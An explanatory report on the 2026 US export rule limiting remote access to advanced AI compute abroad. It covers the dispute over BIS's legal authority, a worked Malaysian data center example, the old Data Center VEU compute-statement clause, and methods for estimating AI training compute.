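Little public data exists on the practice the rule is meant to stop. BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

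The most specific account is a nearly two-year-old interview on the AI Diffusion Rule, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. In it, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of this was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some directly and some probably through Microsoft and Oracle. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, described a large Nvidia cluster hosted by the Malaysian firm YTL Power, across the street from a data center operated by the Chinese company GDS.

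Patel gave no percentage, and three gigawatts of capacity does not mean three gigawatts of AI chips. But even 1 percent of the Malaysian total would be 30 times the limit, assuming one megawatt powers 12 million TPP of H100s. If Patel was roughly right, the rule affects a good deal of existing business as well as future contracts.

Better numbers may come from Malaysia, where the trade minister said in November that data centers will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Operators that apply for licenses before the February deadline will also give BIS a partial count, which will leave out those that don't apply.

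### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. When a company in Hangzhou rents a server in Johor and logs in to it, no item crosses a border, so BIS has to show that the rental still counts as one of the three.

According to Legal 500, BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity falls outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. That advice is the main evidence against BIS having authority over remote access. BIS later asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which its backers described as an expansion of BIS's authority. The bill had some support from both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale reasonably infers that BIS thought it needed the bill, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe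 they already have, to avoid a lawsuit.

The license requirement applies to the hardware, and American chips stay under US jurisdiction after they leave the country. The 2018 act also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without moving. Some end uses could already require a license. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to foreign data centers that train models for Chinese companies could require one under its controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement*, 2025). That warning depended on what the models might do, while the new control depends only on where a company is headquartered and whether a compute threshold is met.

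BIS's position is strongest for new shipments, where a seller who knows before export that a Chinese company will use the chips faces an ordinary end-use control. The position is harder to defend for an operator whose chips have been in Johor since 2024 and who takes on a new customer, because the operator can say that it is still the end user and that renting out compute was always the use. The 50 percent reading looks weakest, because BIS says the law has covered these rentals since 2023, while its published advice on cloud computing suggested otherwise. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale add that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing operator would break by continuing without a license after the 90 days.

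A quick court ruling is unlikely. The 2018 act exempts BIS's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part companies normally use to challenge a federal rule, so the question will probably reach a judge only when BIS penalizes someone. Most operators will not want to risk a penalty to get a ruling, because BIS can deny them new chips without winning any argument about the old ones. Suppliers will not risk their own export privileges to prove a customer's legal theory.

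### A Malaysian operator with three customers

For example, a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor might have 1,500 H100s, all installed before November 19, 2026, with 1,200 rented out to three customers and 300 idle.

| Customer | Use | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen games company | Training language models | 500 | 7,916,000 |
| Shanghai online retailer | Ranking products for shoppers | 400 | 6,332,800 |
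| Japanese software firm | Half for its own products, half to train a model for a Beijing carmaker | 300 | 4,749,600 |

No single customer exceeds 12 million, but the operator has to add up all access that counts as "to or for" restricted-country companies.

All the chips the games company uses count, because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The retailer's chips don't count if its system only ranks products and the arrangement has been reported to BIS. The Japanese firm is not a restricted-country company, but its work for the carmaker counts. If the operator counts only the 150 chips that do this work, the total is 650 H100s, or 10,290,800 TPP, and no license is needed under § 744.24. If it counts all 300, the total is 12,665,600 TPP and a license is needed.

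The result could also change if the retailer lets the same system write product descriptions. The exclusion would then no longer apply, and the retailer's 400 chips and the games company's 500 would total 14,248,800 TPP, without counting the Japanese contract. The exclusion may not apply even if the retailer uses the system only for recommendations, because law firms describe it differently. Holland & Knight describes it as covering compute provided exclusively for recommender systems, which would let the operator leave out the retailer's chips. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data center provides computing power only for such a system. This data center also trains language models, so under that reading the retailer's chips would count.

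The games company uses a third of the building's compute and the retailer a little over a quarter, so neither is the primary user under the older 50 percent reading. Together they use 60 percent, but BIS refers to "the" primary user, which suggests that the operator need not add their shares. The wording doesn't quite settle the question. The recommender exclusion is part of § 744.24, so the operator should not assume that it applies here.

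If the operator settles on the lowest count, 10.3 million, it can rent the games company another 107 of its idle H100s. A 108th would bring the total to 12,000,656, and the operator would need a license before handing it over. On any of the higher counts, the operator was already over the limit when the rule took effect and has until February 17 to get a license or cut back.

If the operator now orders 100 B200s for a Malaysian hospital group, the seller needs a license regardless of the number of chips, because they are going to Malaysia. An American parent company would remove that requirement, as long as the seller submitted monthly reports. Section 744.24 would still apply, so the seller would still have to ask about the three customers in Johor.

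## Stating how much compute each end use needs

The Johor operator can work out from its contracts how much capacity each customer rents, but not how much compute the customer's work takes. For about two years, data centers abroad that wanted advance approval to receive chips had to describe that compute. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what these applicants had to submit, includes in paragraph B(7)(iii) a "technology control plan", which it defines only as one "that describes how much compute is required for the various end uses involved". BIS appears to have published no guidance on this clause and no sample plan.

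### The Data Center VEU program

A validated end user (VEU) is a company abroad that BIS vets once, after which suppliers can ship it agreed goods without a license for each shipment. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) dates the general VEU program to 2007. The general program covers only China and India, and its members in 2024 included Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin.

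BIS added a data center branch to its Validated End User program on October 2, 2024, through the Federal Register rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Operators, or suppliers on their behalf, could apply for sites in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except the D:5 countries. Approval covered nearly everything on the Commerce Control List that a data center needs, but an operator could move the goods within the country only to its other approved sites.

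The departments of Commerce (through BIS), Defense, Energy and State reviewed the applications. Their joint committee considered the operator's compliance record, technology control plan, relationships with other companies, ability to prevent misuse of its computers and willingness to accept inspections. The operator's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would stay safe and secure. If the committee rejected an application, the operator could still apply for ordinary licenses.

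An approval letter could include conditions. One example in the rule was a commitment not to "provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern", but BIS did not say what the thresholds were. The remote access rule has since set a threshold.

Every January and July, approved operators had to report to BIS which chips they had, when each delivery arrived, who received it, and how they and their customers were using the compute. BIS could have compared these reports with the forecast in the application. It also treated the application as a continuing statement of fact, so operators had to report any material change promptly. For example, an operator that had applied for chips to run a translation service would have had to tell BIS if it gave most of them to a customer training models.

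BIS expected ten applications and, in its paperwork estimate, counted them with ordinary license forms, which it said take an average of 29.4 minutes each. Half an hour is too short for an operator with dozens of customers to estimate how much compute each one needs, so BIS probably gave little thought to the work involved.

Nixon Peabody found no approved data centers on the day the program opened, and no completed plan appears to have become public since then. Under BIS's *Part 748*, license application information stays confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves its release. BIS probably handled requests under this program the same way, so some operators may have written plans that have not been made public.

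### The reason for the chips

Under paragraph B(1), applicants also had to describe the controlled items the data center required and explain why it needed them. The compute figures are the natural way to support that explanation. If an operator ordered 10,000 H100s and its end uses needed 4,000 in total, it would still have to explain the other 6,000. Elsewhere in the application, the operator had to state the items' intended end uses but did not have to give quantities. The rest of the list covered security, customers, military ties, suppliers, the network and staff training.

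BIS placed the compute clause in the information security plan, next to the plan for logging and monitoring. This suggests that the clause has a second purpose. An operator that knows how much compute a customer's work should take can notice when the customer uses five times as much, which could mean that an intruder has got in or that the customer is reselling capacity.

Justifying an order and detecting misuse require different figures. Suppose a translation company uses 300 chips on an ordinary day and 450 on its busiest. To justify an order, the operator needs the peak figure of 450, plus some spares. To detect misuse, it needs the ordinary pattern, because a customer that suddenly uses 450 chips every night may be doing something else. BIS did not say which figure it wanted, so a careful applicant would have given both.

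### The split of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule split the program into two types of authorization. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies from the United States and certain allied countries could seek a universal authorization to build data centers in most of the world. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo could seek a national authorization for specified locations, up to a specified scale.

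The national version mattered most in countries such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, where the rule capped the total TPP that companies without an authorization could import. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) says that a company with national status could get more than six times the TPP otherwise allowed for its whole country. This would have given applicants a strong incentive to overstate their need.

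BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required a company with universal status to keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could therefore put up to 50,000 abroad, including up to 25,000 outside the allied group and up to 7,000 in any one country outside it, such as India. BIS could check compliance using a list of chips and their locations, without knowing how much compute any workload needed.

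It could not check the limits on training that way. Without BIS's permission, authorized operators could not train a model above the control threshold of 10^26 operations outside the allied countries. They could run such a model there, and could fine-tune it (train the finished model further) using up to 25 percent of the original training operations. For a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the allowance was 5 × 10^25. An operator had to know how many operations its customers used for fine-tuning, and a compute statement could supply that kind of figure.

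BIS kept the compute clause unchanged but amended several requirements around it. The November 2024 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required every data center applicant to list its current and potential customers. After January 2025, only national applicants had to do so, and they also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. A universal applicant could now state how much compute each end use needed without naming the users, which made the figures harder to check.

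Companies did not have to comply with most of the new rule until May 15, 2025 (BIS, 2025), and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time whether some parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance still applied.

### What BIS left open

BIS did not tell applicants which unit to use, how to make the estimate, what period it should cover or how accurate it had to be. Each of these can greatly change the estimate.

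A training run of 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers takes about 11,700 chip-days on H100s at peak speed (one chip-day is one chip working for one day). The number of chips needed depends on the schedule and on utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

| Utilization | Finished in 30 days | Finished in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 390 H100s (6.2 million TPP) | 130 H100s (2.1 million TPP) |
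| 40 percent | 975 H100s (15.4 million TPP) | 325 H100s (5.1 million TPP) |

An applicant could have given any of these four answers for the same work, and the largest is 7.5 times the smallest. Under today's rules, whether the operator needs a license could also depend on the schedule. At 40 percent utilization, a restricted-country company that wants the model in 30 days needs more than 12 million TPP, while one that can wait 90 days needs less than half of that.

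If an applicant wrote only "10^24 operations", the figure would be correct, but an official could not work out from it how many chips to approve. "975 H100s" gives the number of chips but leaves out the schedule and utilization it depends on. Neither figure shows how far off the estimate of 10^24 might be.

BIS gave more precise instructions elsewhere. Its formula for TPP specifies the unit and the bit length. When BIS let developers ask it to confirm that a model's training took too few operations for the weight control to apply, it referred them to technical notes on how to classify a model.

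The looser wording is defensible because data centers do very different kinds of work, and a hospital network and a cloud company may not be able to use the same method. BIS expected only ten applicants and could ask each for more information, so officials could settle the units by phone. The same clause would work badly for hundreds of applications, because officials would have to convert every plan into common terms before comparing them, and applicants would not know what kind of answer was good enough.

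### Other documents with similar names

The name "technology control plan" was also misleading. In ordinary export control practice, a technology control plan describes how an organization will keep controlled technology from people who are not authorized to have it. A university laboratory's plan for a controlled instrument, for example, might list who may enter the room, the locks on the door, the rules for storing data and the training each person must complete, but it would not include how many hours the instrument needs to run.

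BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* uses similar terms for satellites. An exporter launching one from a country outside NATO and the major non-NATO allies needs a technology transfer control plan approved by the Defense Department and an encryption technology control plan approved by the National Security Agency, or at least advanced drafts of them. These plans are meant to protect information during a foreign launch.

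Data center applicants had to supply most of the contents of an ordinary technology control plan under other headings, such as physical security, employee access and personnel checks. A compliance officer who submitted the company's standard plan would have repeated those answers and left out the compute. This was an easy mistake to make. Export Compliance Daily (2024) listed "a technology control plan" among the security documents in its summary of the application, without mentioning compute.

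Supplement No. 2 also contains an older requirement, the security safeguard plan for high-performance computers. Applicants must include a plan, signed by the end user, to send such a computer to certain countries, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, or to upgrade one already there. The plan is meant to ensure that buyers use the computers peacefully. The application must also give the computer's "adjusted peak performance", an older measure of speed. BIS learns how fast the computer is and how the owner will guard it, but gets no estimate of how much computing the owner's work requires.

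A description of the machine may have been enough to judge its use when a typical buyer was a weather service or a university with one machine and fairly stable users. In a cloud data center, the customers can change every week and the same chips can do very different work, so a description of the machine is a much weaker guide to its use.

### What applicants have to state now

The November 2026 rule ended the data center authorization, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created three months before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS describes that part of the rule as a formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule, but Holland & Knight and National Law Review (2026) both list the authorization among the provisions removed. National Law Review adds that the general VEU program remains. The compute clause applied only to data center requests, so no one has had to answer it since November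 19, 2026.

BIS still collects related information in several places, but none of the requirements below calls for an estimate of compute for each end use.

As of August 2026, anyone applying to export advanced AI chips had to attach a purchase order or similar contract, and BIS generally would not license more chips than the order specified. The instructions also referred to the Diffusion Rule's country allocations, which no longer exist, so applicants need to check the current wording. A purchase order shows that a buyer has agreed to pay for the chips, but the buyer may have ordered more than it needs, to resell some or to prepare for growth. The letter that explains the TPP calculation is a sensible place to explain why the buyer needs the compute.

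Under the case-by-case policy for sales to China, if the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must name the remote users and verify that no one will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorization. Neither requirement covers how much compute each user needs.

Operators file the report for the recommender-system exclusion online, and § 744.24(b)(2) specifies what it must contain. To support the report, an operator needs records that separate the chips running the recommender system from those doing other work.

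Before shipping to a foreign data center, an exporter must obtain information on how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, WilmerHale says the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. National Law Review calls the missing information a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, an operator with an up-to-date list of customers, uses and capacity will find it easier to buy chips.

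No rule prescribes how an operator applying for a license before the February 17 deadline should explain the compute its customers use, so each operator has to decide for itself. Because BIS decides these applications case by case, an explanation that an official can follow is worth the effort.

### A layout for the statement

A usable statement can be a table with one row for each combination of customer and end use, and eight columns.

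| Column | What to enter | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| End use | One kind of work, such as training, fine-tuning, answering users' questions or ranking products | An official cannot tell which rules apply |
| Customer | The company, its headquarters and ultimate parent, and anyone it is doing the work for | The operator cannot add up the capacity that serves restricted-country companies |
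| Method | A calculation from the size of the model, a measurement of earlier work, or a comparison with similar work | No one can repeat the estimate |
| Operations or rate | Total operations for a job that ends, or operations per second for a continuing service, with the bit length | Two rows may look comparable when they are not |
| Period | Start and end dates, and the busy hours if demand varies | A total cannot be converted into chips |
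| Utilization | The expected share of peak speed, and the evidence for it | The number of chips may be wrong by a factor of two or more |
| Chips | Model, number and total TPP | The statement cannot be compared with the purchase order |
| Uncertainty | A low and a high number of chips, and the assumption that matters most | A rough guess looks like a measurement |

The compute needed for training is easiest to state as a total, because the job has an end. A service that answers questions has no set end, so the operator should give the rate of compute it needs at the busiest time. Combining a total and a rate in one row makes the figures meaningless.

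Work that the law might treat differently should go in separate rows. If the Johor operator puts the Japanese firm's own products and the firm's work for the Beijing carmaker in one row, an official can't see that the operator is counting only half the firm's chips toward the threshold, or ask why. The Shanghai retailer's ranking system also needs its own row, separate from any work on product descriptions.

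Idle chips, spares and machines under repair should also have rows. The Johor data center has 300 idle H100s. Listing them as unassigned and saying what they are for is safer than spreading them among customers so that every chip appears to have a purpose. Data centers need some spare capacity, and an official who compared the statement with the customers' contracts would notice the mismatch.

Adding up the rows can overstate the need when customers share chips. Suppose a service uses 700 chips by day and 200 at night, when a training job uses another 500. The two rows add up to 1,200 chips, but the data center never uses more than 700 at once. If the period column gives the hours when each use runs, an official can see that 700 chips are enough.

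In the uncertainty column, a range with a stated cause, such as "500 to 900 chips, depending mainly on utilization", will usually still be true six months later. A single precise figure may look more professional to an applicant, but it can become wrong if customers change their plans or a model needs more training than its developers expected. Stating the cause also lets an official ask for evidence about utilization instead of questioning the whole estimate.

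The operator can fill in how many chips each customer rents, but often only the customer knows how large its model is or how long the training should take. The end user has to sign the security safeguard plan, and customers could likewise sign and date their own rows, so that an official can see who made each estimate and ask them about it.

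## Estimating the compute needed to train a model

A customer filling in the row for a training job can work out the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of text it learns from, or from the chips used and how long they run. BIS has prescribed neither method. The European Commission (2025), the European Union's executive body, describes both in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, because EU law ties some of a developer's duties to training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, sets out the same two methods in *Estimation* and uses them to fill a public database of AI models. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which advised the Commission's research service on the subject.

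### Counting from the model

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how to correct each weight. They also calculate how to correct the numbers that flow between layers, so that the earlier layers can be adjusted. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per weight, for a total of six. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with scale, uses the same breakdown.

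In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another model had 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about 1.7 times as many. The size of a customer's model is therefore not enough to estimate the compute it needs. Tokens count each time the model is trained on them. A third model in the Commission's list had 61 billion tokens of text but went through them 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion tokens.

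The number of active parameters is smaller than the total in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of weights and uses only a few for each token. Epoch AI counts only the groups in use, because the others add no operations. The Commission's formula is for dense models, which use every weight for every token, and it defines the parameter count as the total. An applicant who applies that definition to a mixture-of-experts model can overstate the operations more than tenfold.

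The 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, puts the usual range at 5 to 8. The main thing the formula leaves out is attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier tokens in the same passage. Attention takes more operations per token as passages get longer. In the usual design, it increases the formula's total by a fraction roughly equal to the passage length divided by the product of 12 and the model's width, which is the number of values the model keeps for each token. For a width of 4,000 and passages of 4,000 tokens, that is about 8 percent. With the same width and passages of 128,000 tokens, attention would take more than twice as many operations as everything else, unless the developer used one of the now-common forms of attention that need fewer operations.

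The Commission limits the formula to models that are large relative to the passage length. But in its footnote, it compares the passage length with the number of parameters, and practically every language model passes that test. The Commission probably meant the model's width.

### Counting from the chips

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Another of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. For a mixture of chips, the developer uses the average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

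Developers usually know the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed exactly, but utilization is uncertain. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and they lose more time when a machine fails and the run has to restart. Many developers also have the chips repeat some calculations to save memory, which takes time but adds nothing to the useful total. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, and it prefers to count operations from the model when it can, so that it doesn't have to guess utilization. The evidence for the usual range is thin, since Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth in training compute had utilization estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates rose slightly over time, by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

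"Utilization" also has a looser meaning that can cause problems in an application. Data center software often reports the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, which can be 95 percent even when the chip is running at a third of its peak arithmetic speed. The Commission's formula needs the share of peak speed, though the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

Some developers achieve much higher utilization than the usual range. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's formula to each stage of training. For the largest model, it estimates 4.6 × 10^23 operations, 65 percent of the theoretical peak of 7.1 × 10^23. The developers measured utilization while training a smaller model and assumed that the largest would match it. Their total is about 2.2 times what they would have reported with a uniform 30 percent, which they call a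 conservative assumption.

Whether assuming 30 percent utilization is conservative depends on what the developer is estimating. When a developer calculates total operations from chip-hours, a low utilization gives a lower total, which can put the estimate under a legal threshold on operations. The same assumption raises the estimate when the developer calculates how many chips it needs to perform a given number of operations, which helps it justify a larger request. A customer that achieves 65 percent utilization but assumes 30 percent would ask for more than twice the chips it needs.

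### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

Few developers publish enough to try both methods on the same model, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

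6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. All the training took 2.788 million chip-hours:

2.788 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 operations at peak speed

The count from the model is 33 percent of this peak. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, which took 2.664 million of the hours. Most of the other hours went to training the model to handle longer passages. Counting only the pre-training hours lowers the peak to 9.5 × 10^24 operations and raises utilization to about 35 percent.

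| Method, pre-training only | Operations |
|---|---|
| From the model, with a factor of 6 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| From the model, with a factor of 5 to 8 | 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^24 |
| From the chips, at 30 percent utilization | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| From the chips, at 40 percent utilization | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| From the chips, at 50 percent utilization | 4.7 × 10^24 |

Chip-hours alone can't produce 3.3 × 10^24, because the 35 percent utilization comes from the other method. Comparing the two methods is still a useful check, since 35 percent is ordinary for a large run. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would have raised the model-based count to about 6 × 10^25, six times what DeepSeek's chips could have done at full speed, so the error would have been obvious.

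Utilization depends on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. Its utilization was about 35 percent measured against the 16-bit peak, but only about 17 percent against the 8-bit peak. An applicant who applies the 35 percent figure to the 8-bit peak will underestimate the training time by about half. The Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its bit length.

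The Commission lets developers choose either method, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, and in their best judgment the result must be accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer in DeepSeek's position that counted from the chips and assumed they ran at 50 percent of peak performance, as the Commission does in its examples, would report 4.7 × 10^24 operations. The count from the model is 31 percent lower, just outside the margin.

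### What 12 million TPP can train

At 40 percent utilization, the remote access rule's 12 million TPP (7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits) performs about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day, or 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. That is slightly less than 10^25, the training compute at which EU law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

A customer that matched DeepSeek's 33 percent utilization could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training on this capacity in about five months. At 40 percent, it would need a little over four months. The Shenzhen games company in the Johor example, with 500 H100s, is well below the threshold but could still repeat the training in under eight months.

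A year may be too long to assume for a training run. Using a simple model of opportunity costs, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are usually a poor choice because better chips and training methods become available during the run. Nine months at the threshold gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, so the yearly total could reach 1.9 × 10^25 if the customer kept utilization at 40 percent. DeepSeek's 17 percent suggests that this would be hard.

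DeepSeek has since trained a larger model. According to The Decoder, V4-Pro, previewed in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Training it takes about 2.9 × 10^23 operations per trillion tokens. If DeepSeek used 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as for V3, pre-training would take 8.8 × 10^24 operations. Chips totaling 12 million TPP would need eleven months to do this at 40 percent utilization.

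### The largest training runs of 2026

The leading American developers train on a much larger scale and rarely publish their totals. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the energy and materials that computing requires, puts frontier runs in 2026 at about 3 × 10^26. That is probably too low, since it is below Epoch AI's figure for a 2025 model.

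Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest training runs a year later would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* finds slower growth, about 3.5-fold a year, based on twelve models going back to 2012.

| Estimate | Operations | Time on 12 million TPP at 40 percent |
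|---|---|---|
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, frontier runs in 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | 32 years |
| Epoch AI, Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |
| Epoch AI's growth rate applied to Grok 4, mid-2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 260 years |

The last row is an extrapolation, and developers do not always follow the trend. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips. Several companies now have that many, so capacity is no longer an obstacle.

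All of these figures have wide error ranges. Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three grades. A "confident" estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Even at the best grade, the range for Grok 4 would be 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27. Epoch AI grades an estimate "confident" only if the developer has reported the details or if only a minor one, such as utilization, has to be assumed.

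When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the compute from the model's test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute on each test, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. In a list of models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI used this method to estimate Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 1.6 × 10^25 and labeled the figure low-precision. Applicants usually can't use this method because their models don't exist yet, but an official might use it to check a claim about a customer's previous model.

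Epoch AI's factor of three is wider than the Commission's 30 percent because Epoch AI estimates from outside, without the developer's logs. If an applicant submits a range as wide as Epoch AI's for work its customer has already done, it is either missing records or withholding them.

### What counts toward the total

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer assessing whether its model crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold generally counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For other models, only the compute that directly updates the weights counts.

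| Work | Included in the EU's cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Testing the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
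| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one learned | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text that a model generates to train itself or another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find those 10. The compute for a failed experiment does not count, even if the researchers learned a great deal from it, because the experiment affected the model through their decisions rather than through its weights.

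The list does not cover training runs that go wrong and restart from an earlier saved copy. Under the general rule, the compute used for the discarded training probably does not count toward the total, since nothing from it ends up in the model. DeepSeek reported no such restarts for V3, but other developers may have lost weeks of training this way.

These exclusions make sense for a law about what a model can do, but an export official who applied them would underestimate the chips needed, because every excluded item takes chip time. A data center that orders only enough chips for the EU total will have no capacity for testing, helper models or failed runs. The applicant should use the Commission's formulas to estimate the operations in each job but also list the excluded jobs.

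### Reinforcement learning

The formula of 6 operations per active parameter per token also misses reinforcement learning, a growing share of training itself. In this part of post-training, the stages after pre-training, a developer has the model attempt many problems, grades the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours.

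That share was normal at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently took about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques made it worthwhile to do much more post-training, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that the gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Counting compute only from the base model's training text would give the same total for all these models.

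Pre-training still matters. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* summarizes measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026, which show little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. An applicant can't assume that either stage is negligible, so it has to ask the customer about both.

Reinforcement learning takes about two operations per active parameter for each token the model writes, and six more for each token it then learns from. If it learns from everything it writes, the total is eight. Suppose a developer puts a model of DeepSeek-V3's size through 10 trillion such tokens:

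8 × 37 × 10^9 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

This is slightly less than V3's pre-training, but it would take far more chip time. Utilization is low while a model generates text because the chips mostly wait for memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on H800s. At 10 percent, the 10 trillion tokens would take 8.3 million H800-hours, about three times as many as V3's pre-training. A developer that uses one utilization figure for its whole project will badly underestimate the chips it needs for this stage.

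### Experiments before the final run

DeepSeek notes that its 2.788 million chip-hours exclude earlier research and trial runs to compare designs. That work can take much more compute than the final run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much three companies spent on compute for research and development and how much of that went to the final training runs of released models.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
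|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | 8.1 |

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, but the costs of their final training runs are estimates. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 24. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only rented compute, so if its own machines did mostly research, the true share for final runs is smaller than estimated.

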